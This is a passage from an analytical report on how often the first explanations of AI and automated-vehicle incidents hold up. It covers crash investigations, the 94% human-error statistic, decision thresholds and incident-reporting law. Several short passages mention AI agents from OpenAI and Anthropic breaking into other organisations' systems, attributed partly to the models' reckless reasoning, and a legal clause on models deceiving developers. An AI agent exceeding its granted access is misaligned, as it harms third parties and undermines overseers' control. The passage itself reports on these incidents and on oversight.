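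In June, Moir's own detectives called the crash "entirely avoidable". The operator's phone had been streaming a television programme up to the minute of the crash, and interior video showed her repeatedly looking down. The road was also better lit than it appeared in the car's video.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, took 20 months to finish its inquiry. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists several failures by Uber as contributing factors, namely poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to address the inattention that automation encourages. It then lists Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while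 impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The car's records cast doubt on the claim that the crash was unavoidable. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. At that speed, a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds, and an alert driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 60 metres to stop. A person might have seen her later than the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

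Moir's explanation was wrong because Herzberg's crossing contributed to the crash but did not make it unavoidable. The detectives' finding, as Phoenix New Times describes it, would get a better grade. It was right about the operator but left out Uber's part. An audit therefore needs a fixed rule for which account to grade, or the auditors could choose whichever one gives the result they expect.

On 17 April 2021 a Tesla crashed and burned in Spring, Texas, killing both men in it. The Associated Press reported in *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) that authorities were certain nobody had been driving, largely because one body was in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. The Associated Press said it was unclear whether the car's driver-assistance system had been on, but the motoring site The Drive reported that many observers suspected misuse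 of Autopilot, Tesla's name for that system.

In its preliminary report of 10 May, the NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause from it. In October, after examining the steering wheel and the car's data recorder, the NTSB (2021) announced that the driver's seat and front passenger seat were both occupied at the time of the crash.

The NTSB released its final report in February 2023. The driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact, according to Fortune (2023), and Autopilot could not have worked on that street, which had no lane lines. Shepardson and Jin of Reuters report that the probable cause was speeding, alcohol impairment and the driver's failure to control the car. The NTSB also found no sign that the owner had ever used Autopilot in the car.

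The claim that nobody was driving was wrong, and so was the theory about Autopilot based on it. The authorities correctly described where the bodies were, but made the understandable mistake of assuming that the men had been in the same places before the crash.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. At first, Cruise said that the other driver had caused the accident and that its own car had braked hard, but didn't mention that the taxi, after stopping, had moved again to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

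Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report came out in January 2024. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent found that the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which is why the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. The first account was incomplete because, although the other driver started the accident, Cruise's software made it worse.

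Moir and the Texas authorities had drawn conclusions from limited evidence. Cruise's staff had the video and knew about the dragging by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise, which would normally be a reason for caution, but its main findings embarrassed its client. In November 2024 Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the accident.

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card, the Apple Card, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. He blamed a sexist algorithm, and other customers described similar experiences. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. The department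 attributed differences in credit limits between spouses to ordinary factors such as credit history and debt, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

The stated cause, "a sexist algorithm", was probably wrong, but this grade is less certain than the others. The regulator was looking for unlawful discrimination, which isn't quite the same as checking whether sex affected one couple's limits.

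### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent failures seldom have a comparable final report. The Pentagon hasn't published its findings on Minab, for example, and no outside investigator has tested the companies' explanations of Claude Code's decline or the Kiro outage. That may change, since the Australian government opened an investigation in September 2026 after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, according to Wang and colleagues.

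Anthropic's first account of its agents' break-ins, which Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July, is one of the few that have been revised after detailed tests. Anthropic initially blamed an operational failure but later added its models' own faults, so the first account was incomplete. Because Anthropic was checking its own work, METR's independent investigation could change this assessment again.

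A Swedish case shows how quickly a stated cause can be disputed. On 14 October 2026, Landymore wrote in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) that an AI agent had reportedly deleted the final cut of a reality competition. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed the same day. Two days later, Prada reported in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026) that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup. TV4 had to re-edit the whole season of the show, *The Challenge Sverige*, and postpone it until 2027. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) also reported TV4's denial that a rogue agent had deleted the footage.

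Wang and colleagues count this as one of their two contradicted records. TV4 had good access to the evidence, and a failed backup is embarrassing to admit. But the denial depends on the broadcaster's word, and "human error" could include someone carelessly giving software too much access. The strict grade is therefore unresolved, although the original story is probably wrong.

| Case | First stated cause | Later finding | Grade |
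| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe, 2018 | The pedestrian appeared too suddenly to avoid | A distracted operator and Uber's poor safety management | Wrong |
| Spring, 2021 | Nobody was in the driver's seat | A driver who had been drinking was speeding and lost control | Wrong |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Another driver threw the pedestrian into the taxi's path | True, but the taxi then misread the collision and dragged her | Incomplete |
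| Apple Card, 2019 | A sexist algorithm set the limits | Ordinary credit factors; no unlawful discrimination found | Wrong, less securely |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | An operational failure more than an alignment failure | Operational failure, plus the models' biased reasoning and recklessness | Incomplete |
| Swedish series, 2026 | An AI agent deleted the footage | Human error and a failed backup, according to TV4 | Unresolved |

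None of the six first accounts was confirmed, but we can't estimate from this how often first accounts fail. The cases were hand-picked, and people remember them largely because the explanation changed. Even if the four older cases were a random sample, finding none confirmed would be compatible with a true confirmation rate as high as 49%.

The errors also don't all favour one side. The first accounts cleared the AI company in Tempe and San Francisco but blamed the technology in the Apple Card case. In Spring, Texas, the claim that the driver's seat was empty led people to blame Autopilot. Readers therefore can't correct for these errors just by being more suspicious of companies or of their critics.

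### What 18 confirmed cases out of 30 would mean

Suppose auditors grade 30 investigated incidents and confirm the first stated cause in 18, or 60%. With so few cases, chance could easily have moved that figure up or down. The Wilson interval is a standard way to allow for this. With p as the observed share, n as the number of cases, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

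For 18 out of 30, this gives:

(0.664 ± 0.187) ÷ 1.128 = 42% to 75%

The audit could not show whether first explanations are right more often than wrong. If 60 out of 100 explanations were confirmed, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 69%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and they may not be. If ten of the 30 findings came from one agency, a habit of that agency's investigators could affect all ten grades. Kumar and colleagues found that 24% of one group of records in their catalogue involved actual harm, with a Wilson interval of 20% to 29%. When they allowed for records that came from the same source, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%.

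Unresolved cases add a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose the other 12 cases in the audit are six incomplete explanations, three wrong ones and three unresolved ones. The share of confirmed explanations would stay at 60% if better evidence later confirmed none of the unresolved ones, and rise to 70% if it confirmed all three. Auditors would need better evidence about each unresolved case to narrow this range, since a bigger sample of equally obscure cases wouldn't help. Including sampling error would widen the range to between 42% and 83%.

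Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 33% of the records in which they judged that an agent had acted. But the label for who or what had acted was debatable in 113 of the catalogue's records. When they relabelled those records in the most extreme ways, they found that the share could range from 27% to 42%.

The uncertainty is far greater if the 30 investigated incidents came from a list of 1,000 and nobody investigated the other 970. The share of first explanations that were right would be 1.8% (18 ÷ 1,000) if all 970 were wrong, and 98.8% ((18 + 970) ÷ 1,000) if all 970 were right. Without further assumptions, the share could be anywhere between those figures.

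Neither extreme is believable, so a researcher might assume that between 30% and 80% of the uninvestigated explanations would be confirmed. The range for the full list is then 31% to 79%, which is almost exactly what the researcher assumed, because the 30 careful investigations hardly affect it. How the auditors choose cases matters more than how many they have. If they had picked the 30 at random and arranged an investigation of each one, the interval of 42% to 75% would apply to all 1,000.

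### Why investigated cases are unusual

Official investigators mostly look at incidents where somebody died or a regulator already has authority. The NTSB could demand records from Uber and examine a burnt steering wheel from a crash in Texas, but no equivalent agency examines a chatbot's bad advice. Crashes also leave physical evidence and data recordings, so the causes investigators can establish may differ in kind from those behind other AI failures.

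Controversial incidents also attract investigators. New York's regulator examined the Apple Card because customers complained loudly about bias. If disputed explanations are more likely to be investigated, the investigated cases will make first explanations look less accurate than they generally are.

For example, suppose that 700 of 1,000 first explanations are right, and authorities investigate 2% of those incidents, or 14. They investigate 6% of the other 300, or 18, because those explanations seem odd. An audit of the 32 investigated incidents would then confirm 14 explanations, or 44%, although 70% of all 1,000 are right.

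The bias could also run the other way. A company that finds its first explanation was right has a strong incentive to publish the evidence, while one that finds something worse may say nothing more. An audit that relied on companies' own reports might overstate how often first explanations are right. Since we don't know which effect is stronger, we can't safely assume that the true rate is a little above or a little below the figure from investigated incidents.

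Mandatory reporting could help solve this problem. The EU's AI Act gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident, or less for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. If regulators kept both the likely cause from the first report and the root cause from the final one, they could count how often the stated cause changed across all reported incidents, including those no journalist heard about.

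Comparing a company's earlier and final reports would still fall short of an audit, because the company writes both and may repeat itself. The reporting rules also leave out less serious incidents. But regulators could check a small random sample of final reports against company logs, which would give the first defensible estimate of how often stated causes are correct.

### Accuracy rates from other fields

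Researchers have measured the accuracy of incident reports in other fields. Their results are a useful guide to what can go wrong, but they are not a substitute for the missing rate for AI incident reports.

Perhaps the closest match to the proposed audit comes from road safety. Shinar, Treat and McDonald (1983), in *The validity of police reported accident data*, compared police reports with the findings of a specialist team that had investigated the same crashes in depth. The police were very reliable on facts such as the date, the location and the number of vehicles, but much less reliable on others, including how severe the crash was and whether the road sloped. Officers can usually see those things at the scene but have to infer causes, so police reports are probably no better on causes. Tempe and Spring are consistent with this, since the police had the basic facts right in both cases.

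Medical device reports often contain too little information to judge whether AI contributed to a problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports to US authorities about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 of them (about 25%) and couldn't tell in another 148 (about 34%). Journalists' accounts of AI failures may contain more or less detail than these reports, but an audit could easily leave a similar share of cases unresolved.

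A third set of figures comes from AI systems that diagnose failures of other AI systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark based on failed runs by groups of agents. An automated method correctly identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. A later method, from 2025, identified the step 36.2% of the time, and newer models may well do better.

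The gap between the first two figures matters for an audit of news reports because identifying which part of a system failed is much easier than identifying where things went wrong. A public account that names only "the AI" or "an engineer" covers only the easier part. If auditors count these broad answers as confirmed, they will report a high success rate for explanations that give a developer very little to fix.

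## What wrong causes cost

The harm from a wrong explanation depends on what people do because of it and what they stop looking for. A newspaper that blames the wrong line of a prompt for a chatbot's odd jokes does little harm, but a regulator who accepts the wrong cause of a fatal crash may leave a dangerous product on the road.

It is often possible to show that an explanation was wrong and that harm followed, but much harder to show that a better explanation would have prevented the harm. Claims about how much harm wrong explanations cause therefore usually rest more on argument than on measurement.

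### Three errors and who pays for them

When people blame an AI system that contributed little to an incident, its developer loses business and its users may lose a useful tool. But the people still exposed to the real fault are probably harmed most. At Minab, for example, replacing the targeting software without repairing the old database could leave other outdated targets in it.

New York's regulator spent more than a year on the claim that a sexist algorithm set Apple Card limits, though not all of that work was wasted. Blaming technology did more harm in a case outside AI. IFRC's *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), from the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, describes how false claims linking 5G phone masts to COVID-19 led to threats against telecoms workers and arson attacks on British telecoms equipment, including a mast that served an emergency hospital.

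Clearing an AI system that contributed to an incident leaves its users and people near them exposed to the same fault. In May 2016, the owner of a Tesla died when the car, on Autopilot, failed to detect a truck crossing its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation the following January (NHTSA, 2017). According to BuzzFeed News' *Tesla Cleared In Fatal Autopilot Crash Investigation*, the investigators determined that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds.

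The word "cleared" overstated the regulator's conclusion. Automotive Fleet pointed out that a Bloomberg report called the system "vindicated", although NHTSA had written that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. BuzzFeed News also reported that Tesla's crash rate fell by 40% when Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, was active. NHTSA had compared crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed, which doesn't show whether drivers were using it. Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* reports that a later paper disputed even that comparison.

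The seven seconds suggest that the driver wasn't watching the road, but they don't explain why. NHTSA later investigated whether Autopilot added to the danger by undermining drivers' supervision of the car. If it did, the missed remedy was a stricter check that drivers were paying attention. But by the time the first case closed, Tesla had already added a stricter check, which could lock drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they ignored warnings, so it is hard to say how much harm the reassuring headlines did. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes among the database incidents in which large technology companies' products harmed users, but it's unclear from that count how many crashes a tougher finding in 2017 would have prevented.

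When a report names the right system but the wrong part of it, people waste effort on the wrong repair and may believe they have solved the problem. When Claude Code got worse in early 2026, Anthropic first pointed users to their settings, but changing those couldn't fix the caching bug. Engineers were probably already looking for the bug and fixed it four days later, so the misdirection mainly wasted customers' time.

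A wrong diagnosis can do more harm when police use the system. Richards and colleagues mention that Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Better software would produce fewer false matches, but only rules about what officers must check before an arrest can protect people from those that remain. We don't know whether anyone misdiagnosed the first false arrest, but if the police had changed the right rules after it, they might have avoided at least one of the others.

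### What policy reports took from incident labels

Mistakes in individual reports could also influence policy through statistics. MIT notes that the *World Disasters Report* and TIME magazine have used its AI Incident Tracker, which uses software to label the incidents in AIID. Neither publication relied on the labels for entity, intent or timing.

The *World Disasters Report* includes a chart of AI incidents per year in seven areas of risk, such as misinformation and discrimination. According to the caption, the chart shows how the severity of incidents has changed, but it only counts them. The chart appears alongside a call for systematic monitoring, which would be reasonable whatever caused the incidents.

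Booth's (2026) TIME article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. "Malicious actors" is officially an area of risk, but it is also partly a causal claim because it implies that somebody intended the harm. Booth cautions that nobody had fully validated the software and that some of the overall rise in incidents reflects greater media attention.

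A legislator who accepted the eightfold rise still wouldn't know whom to regulate. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at AIID, told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool the scammers used. The *World Disasters Report* also cites research suggesting that "cheapfakes", crude edits of real recordings, may do as much harm as sophisticated deepfakes. If so, slowing the spread of fraudulent posts might do more good than restricting AI video generators.

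Some of the tracker's other labels look risky to quote in a policy debate. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* once put 35% of incidents in the "high risk" category of the EU's AI Act, but now puts 26% there. Some of that change may come from new incidents and some from the software. When MIT first tested eight models on these labels, four agreed with the human reviewers less often than expected by chance, although the tracker's current model wasn't one of them.

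### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

A causal label had much more influence on American road safety. In a government survey, investigators examined 5,470 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007, a sample that represented about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash they normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) reports that they assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. In the rest, the critical reason was unknown.

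The critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain, and the memo warns against treating it as the cause of the crash or using it to assign fault. If a driver with worn tyres brakes too late on a badly lit road, the investigators might well record a driver error. They chose road design as the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. They also inspected the vehicles mainly from the outside, so they could easily have missed internal faults.

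Similar figures were already in use. Stanford CIS (2013), a research centre on internet law, listed a British study that gave 95% and an American one that gave 99%, which used different definitions. At the time, NHTSA officials were citing 93%, which doesn't appear in the survey's report.

After the memo came out, officials began using its figure to promote automated cars. The figure appears in NHTSA's September 2016 policy on automated vehicles, in a US Department of Transportation press release about that policy, and in NHTSA's *A Vision for Safety* the following year, and its wording became stronger over that time.

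| Document | What it claims about the 94% |
| --- | --- |
| Memo, February 2015 | Investigators assigned the critical reason to the driver |
| Automated vehicles policy, September 2016 | Crashes "can be tied to a human choice or error" |
| Press release, September 2016 | Crashes "are caused by a human choice or error" |
| *A Vision for Safety*, 2017 | Human error is "the major factor" in *fatal* crashes, and automation addresses their "root cause" |
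| NHTSA's website, until January 2022 | *Serious* crashes are "due to human error" |

Within about two and a half years, the last event in the chain was being called the root cause, which is nearly the opposite. The memo also gives no separate figure for fatal or serious crashes. At least some officials presumably knew about the memo's warning, because NHTSA's *Request for Comment on "Federal Automated Vehicles Policy"* (2016) cites the memo.

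The 94% figure is useful to an engineer designing automatic brakes, who needs to know what tends to go wrong in the last few seconds. Inattention and other failures to recognise a hazard made up 41% of the drivers' critical reasons. But it doesn't mean automated cars would prevent 94% of crashes. If they prevented 94 of every 100 crashes but caused 20 new ones, crashes would fall by 74%. Safer roads might also have prevented many of the same 94, perhaps sooner and more cheaply. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* reports that people still disagree on how to judge these vehicles' safety benefits.

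Critics objected to the claim for years. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) pointed out that a senior NHTSA official had ignored his own agency's caution when he told Congress that human choice and error accounted for over 90% of serious crashes. In a January 2022 interview (Transport Topics, *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*), Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, called the claim "dangerous" because it relieved everyone but drivers, including the Department of Transportation, of responsibility. NHTSA removed the figure within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). That month, the department adopted a "safe system" approach, as NTSB (2022) had urged, which covers roads, vehicles and regulation as well as drivers.

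Even after the claim was withdrawn, the World Economic Forum's *Advancing a Safe Vehicle Autonomy Future* (2024) attributes 94% of vehicle accidents to human error and predicts that automation will prevent a large share of them.

Homendy argued that planners, engineers and regulators had escaped scrutiny, and that available solutions had gone unused. She gave the example of repeat drunk drivers, who may need treatment for addiction as well as punishment. Her argument is persuasive, but it doesn't measure how many people died because of the 94% claim. US road deaths rose by 18.4% in the first half of 2021, but NHTSA attributed the recent increases to speeding and other reckless driving, so nobody can simply blame those deaths on the claim.

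In at least one minor case, someone used the figure in an argument it couldn't support. A resident of Weston, Maine, sent the state legislature a copy of the memo with a note supporting a bill, LD 712. In the note, the resident argued that vehicle inspections don't make roads safer, partly because mechanical failure causes only 2% of accidents. According to the memo, its investigators had not inspected the vehicles in detail.

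### How sure to be before acting

People often have to act before they are certain of a cause. Suppose the right fix would save 10 units of harm, where a unit might be a serious injury or a million dollars, and a wrong fix would cost 4. If p is the probability that the stated cause is right, acting is better than doing nothing when:

10p > 4(1 − p), so p > 4 ÷ 14 ≈ 29%

That is a low bar. But a wrong fix may also end the search for the real cause, which then goes on doing harm. If that raises the cost of a wrong fix from 4 to 30, the condition becomes:

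10p > 30(1 − p), so p > 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

Someone who is 50% sure of the cause would gain 3 units on average by acting in the first case (5 − 2) and lose 10 in the second (5 − 15). The evidence about the cause is the same in both cases, and they differ only in whether anyone keeps looking. An organisation can therefore act on much weaker evidence if it makes somebody responsible for continuing the investigation after the fix.

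These thresholds compare acting with doing nothing, but an organisation can usually investigate first. Suppose an inquiry would settle the cause at negligible cost, but the delay would lose 3 of the 10 units that the right fix saves. Waiting is then worth 7p, and if a wrong fix costs 4, acting now is better only when:

10p − 4(1 − p) > 7p, so p > 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 57%

If people are being hurt every day and the delay would lose 8 of the 10 units, the threshold falls to 33%. Anyone who argues for acting immediately should therefore estimate both how much the delay would lose and how likely the cause is to be right.

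### What demanding proof would cost

A rule that nobody may act without proof would protect companies that keep poor records. For example, a carmaker that recorded less data would be less likely to face action from regulators. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* criticizes the US government for not setting requirements for recording data from automated vehicle systems, a gap that hinders both crash investigations and the oversight of defects.

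Such a rule could also discourage reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Presumably, many of them could describe what had gone wrong but not prove why. Some would probably stay silent if a form required proof of the cause, though the study doesn't measure how many. Asking for a "likely cause" first, as the European Commission does, avoids much of this problem.

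A case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, shows why waiting to confirm a cause before acting can be unreasonable. In 2023, students there reportedly shared AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The police had recovered no images, which made their origin hard to trace. Richards and colleagues report that the school still taught students about the consequences of misusing AI. That was sensible, because the lessons cost little and would have been useful even if somebody had made the images with ordinary editing software. The case also prompted calls for new laws, and legislators considering them should look at evidence from many cases.

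Simple measures that are easy to undo, such as requiring a person's approval for risky actions or switching off a feature for a week, need only modest confidence in the cause. But if the complaints then stop, the investigation may stop too, and in that case even a simple measure needs higher confidence.

Bans generally need stronger evidence because they also take a product away from people it never harmed. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026 after an update let people use it to sexualise images of real women and minors, at an estimated 6,700 images an hour, according to Booth. There was little doubt that Grok had produced the images, and a government can lift a block later. xAI responded more narrowly, limiting image generation to paying subscribers and saying it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Such restrictions need less evidence than a national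 block, provided they work.

These calculations leave out the injustice of fining a company or an engineer, or holding them liable, for harm they didn't cause. That is unjust even if the policy does more good than harm on average. Companies also already worry that an honest account of a failure will become evidence against them in court. Penalties based on a first guess would give them another reason to say as little as possible, which could make public explanations worse.

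## What standard of evidence incident reports should meet

Lawmakers have so far addressed the risk of wrong first guesses by requiring very little information about causes in companies' first reports. No AI law yet specifies how much evidence a company needs before naming a cause, and journalists and database editors have no agreed standard either.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules matter most in December 2026.

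| Rule | Status | Deadline for the first report | What the company must tell about the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, on high-risk systems | In application since August 2026, but the rules defining these systems start in December 2027 or later | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | That the system probably played a part |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice, on the most capable general-purpose models | In application since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code | The chain of events first, a root cause analysis later |
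| California's SB 53, on frontier models | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing beyond a short description |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier models | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Nothing beyond a short description |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act contains the most explicit causal test. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, suspecting a link is enough. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers can also send an incomplete report and complete it later. They can report before they know why the system failed. That seems a sensible threshold, because a mistaken report does little harm and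 is easy to correct.

One weakness of the test is that a company that blames something other than its AI system may conclude that it has nothing to report, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. Amazon's outage of December 2025 was far too small to qualify as a serious incident, but another company could argue "user error, not AI" after a fatal accident. That argument should fail in most cases because the definition covers indirect causes, provided somebody outside the company finds out about the accident.

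Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers can still run an ablation on a copy before doing so. It is less clear whether the rule covers an emergency rollback, which is more a repair than an investigation, but a careful company would save the old version first anyway.

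Article 73 probably has little effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published on EUR-Lex, took effect in late July 2026. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amended *Article 113* doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed parts, but it does postpone most of the section that classifies systems as high-risk, and Article 73 applies to providers of those systems.

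The guidance is also late: the European Commission was supposed to issue it by August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but there doesn't appear to be one yet.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission's template for these reports has two open questions about causes, which Sidhu and colleagues quote as "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?"

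Companies can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Ezell and colleagues criticised its third draft for requiring a "root cause analysis" without explaining how to do one or what information to base it on. The final Code, from July 2025, is somewhat more specific, but it still has no test for whether the analysis is right. The analysis should describe the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. Companies can leave the analysis out of the first report, but they must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

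The first real use of these powers has focused more on facts than on causes. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, the EU's AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and requested more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. According to a Commission spokesperson, whose comments are summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a request for further information covers how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their practices since. That list doesn't include why the incidents happened, although a company can hardly choose new safeguards without some view of the cause.

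Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

American state law is narrower. California's definition of a "critical safety incident", as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, has four parts. Two require death or bodily injury, from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. New York adopted California's definition in place of its own, which had required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack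 injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the deception clause, and even that is arguable. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

### How much to ask in a first report

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, observe that proposals for AI incident reporting have different and sometimes conflicting designs and goals. Three proposals differ sharply on causes: the OECD's framework, which has 29 criteria; a set of standard components for mandatory reports, proposed by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); and a template that Sidhu and colleagues published in July 2026.

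| Proposal | Causes in the first report | Technical detail | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | How people used the system, its autonomy and other systems involved | Reporters must classify a cause before anyone has tested it |
| CSET | Detailed causal categories from the outset | System cards, model cards and datasheets | A heavy burden on a small company or a member of the public |
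| Sidhu and colleagues | Suspected contributing factors; several allowed, or "unknown" | Model name and version, configuration, known limitations | No confidence mark for each cause |

The OECD's distinction between a direct cause and a contributing factor is useful in a final report. In the first week it encourages guessing, and once somebody ticks "human error", the label may remain even if later evidence doesn't support it. The Commission instead asks open questions, which, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, may produce uninformative answers if they come without enough guidance and no formal investigation follows.

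Sidhu and colleagues' template seems the best of these for a first report. It has a separate box for what the system did, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations there, and follow-up reports carry the same ID as the first. Reporters mark dates and numbers of people harmed as known, estimated or unknown, but they can't do the same for each suspected cause. The form also has no space for the evidence behind a cause or for ruled-out causes, though all three would be easy to add.

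A first report should prioritize evidence that will soon disappear. The company should at least state the exact model version, list every recent change to the model and its harness, and confirm that it has stopped automatically deleting relevant logs. A model card is less urgent because it will usually still be available in six months.

### What aviation does

Aviation investigators publish the facts and the cause separately. Under international rules known as Annex 13, they should produce a preliminary report within 30 days of a major accident and aim to finish within a year. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

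A preliminary report from the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the facts collected so far and names no cause. Investigators then test explanations, often for more than a year, and the Board's members vote on a probable cause. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions can join the inquiry as parties. They supply engineers and records and may propose findings, but they take no part in the Board's analysis or vote. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. Federal law keeps the Board's report out of lawsuits for damages, though the people suing can still use the underlying facts.

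The NTSB uses the same system for some car crashes. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Tesla published its own account during the investigation, blaming the driver for not paying attention. The NTSB removed the company as a party, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In its final report in 2020, the NTSB agreed that the driver was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, but it also found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations. Tesla's account was incomplete, and the rule against early explanations exists to keep the public from accepting such accounts before the investigation is finished.

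Separating facts from causes would be the easiest practice to carry over to AI. Within a month of an incident, a company could publish a dated account of what happened and leave the cause blank. Keeping blame separate would also help, because companies fear lawsuits.

It is hard to let the developer help with an investigation without letting it control the findings. A crash investigator can examine a wing without the manufacturer's permission, but often only the developer can run the model that failed. If its engineers choose and run all the tests, they largely determine which causes can be found. METR therefore wants independent investigators to be able to run the models themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants them to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search training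 data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Other parts of the model fit AI badly:

- Aircraft accidents are rare and obvious, whereas a chatbot may fail in small ways thousands of times a day. METR's answer is for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious ones in depth.
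- Large airliners must carry recorders built to a common standard. AI agents have no equivalent, so the quality of the evidence depends on each company's choices.
- A year is a long time for a product that changes every few weeks. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries first to establish the basic facts.

If engineers have saved an agent's state, they can rerun roughly the same incident hundreds of times with one thing changed, which aviation investigators can't do with a crash. AI investigators should therefore be able to reach firmer conclusions about some causes than aviation investigators can, and reach them faster.

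### How much outside assessors can see

Companies have started to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

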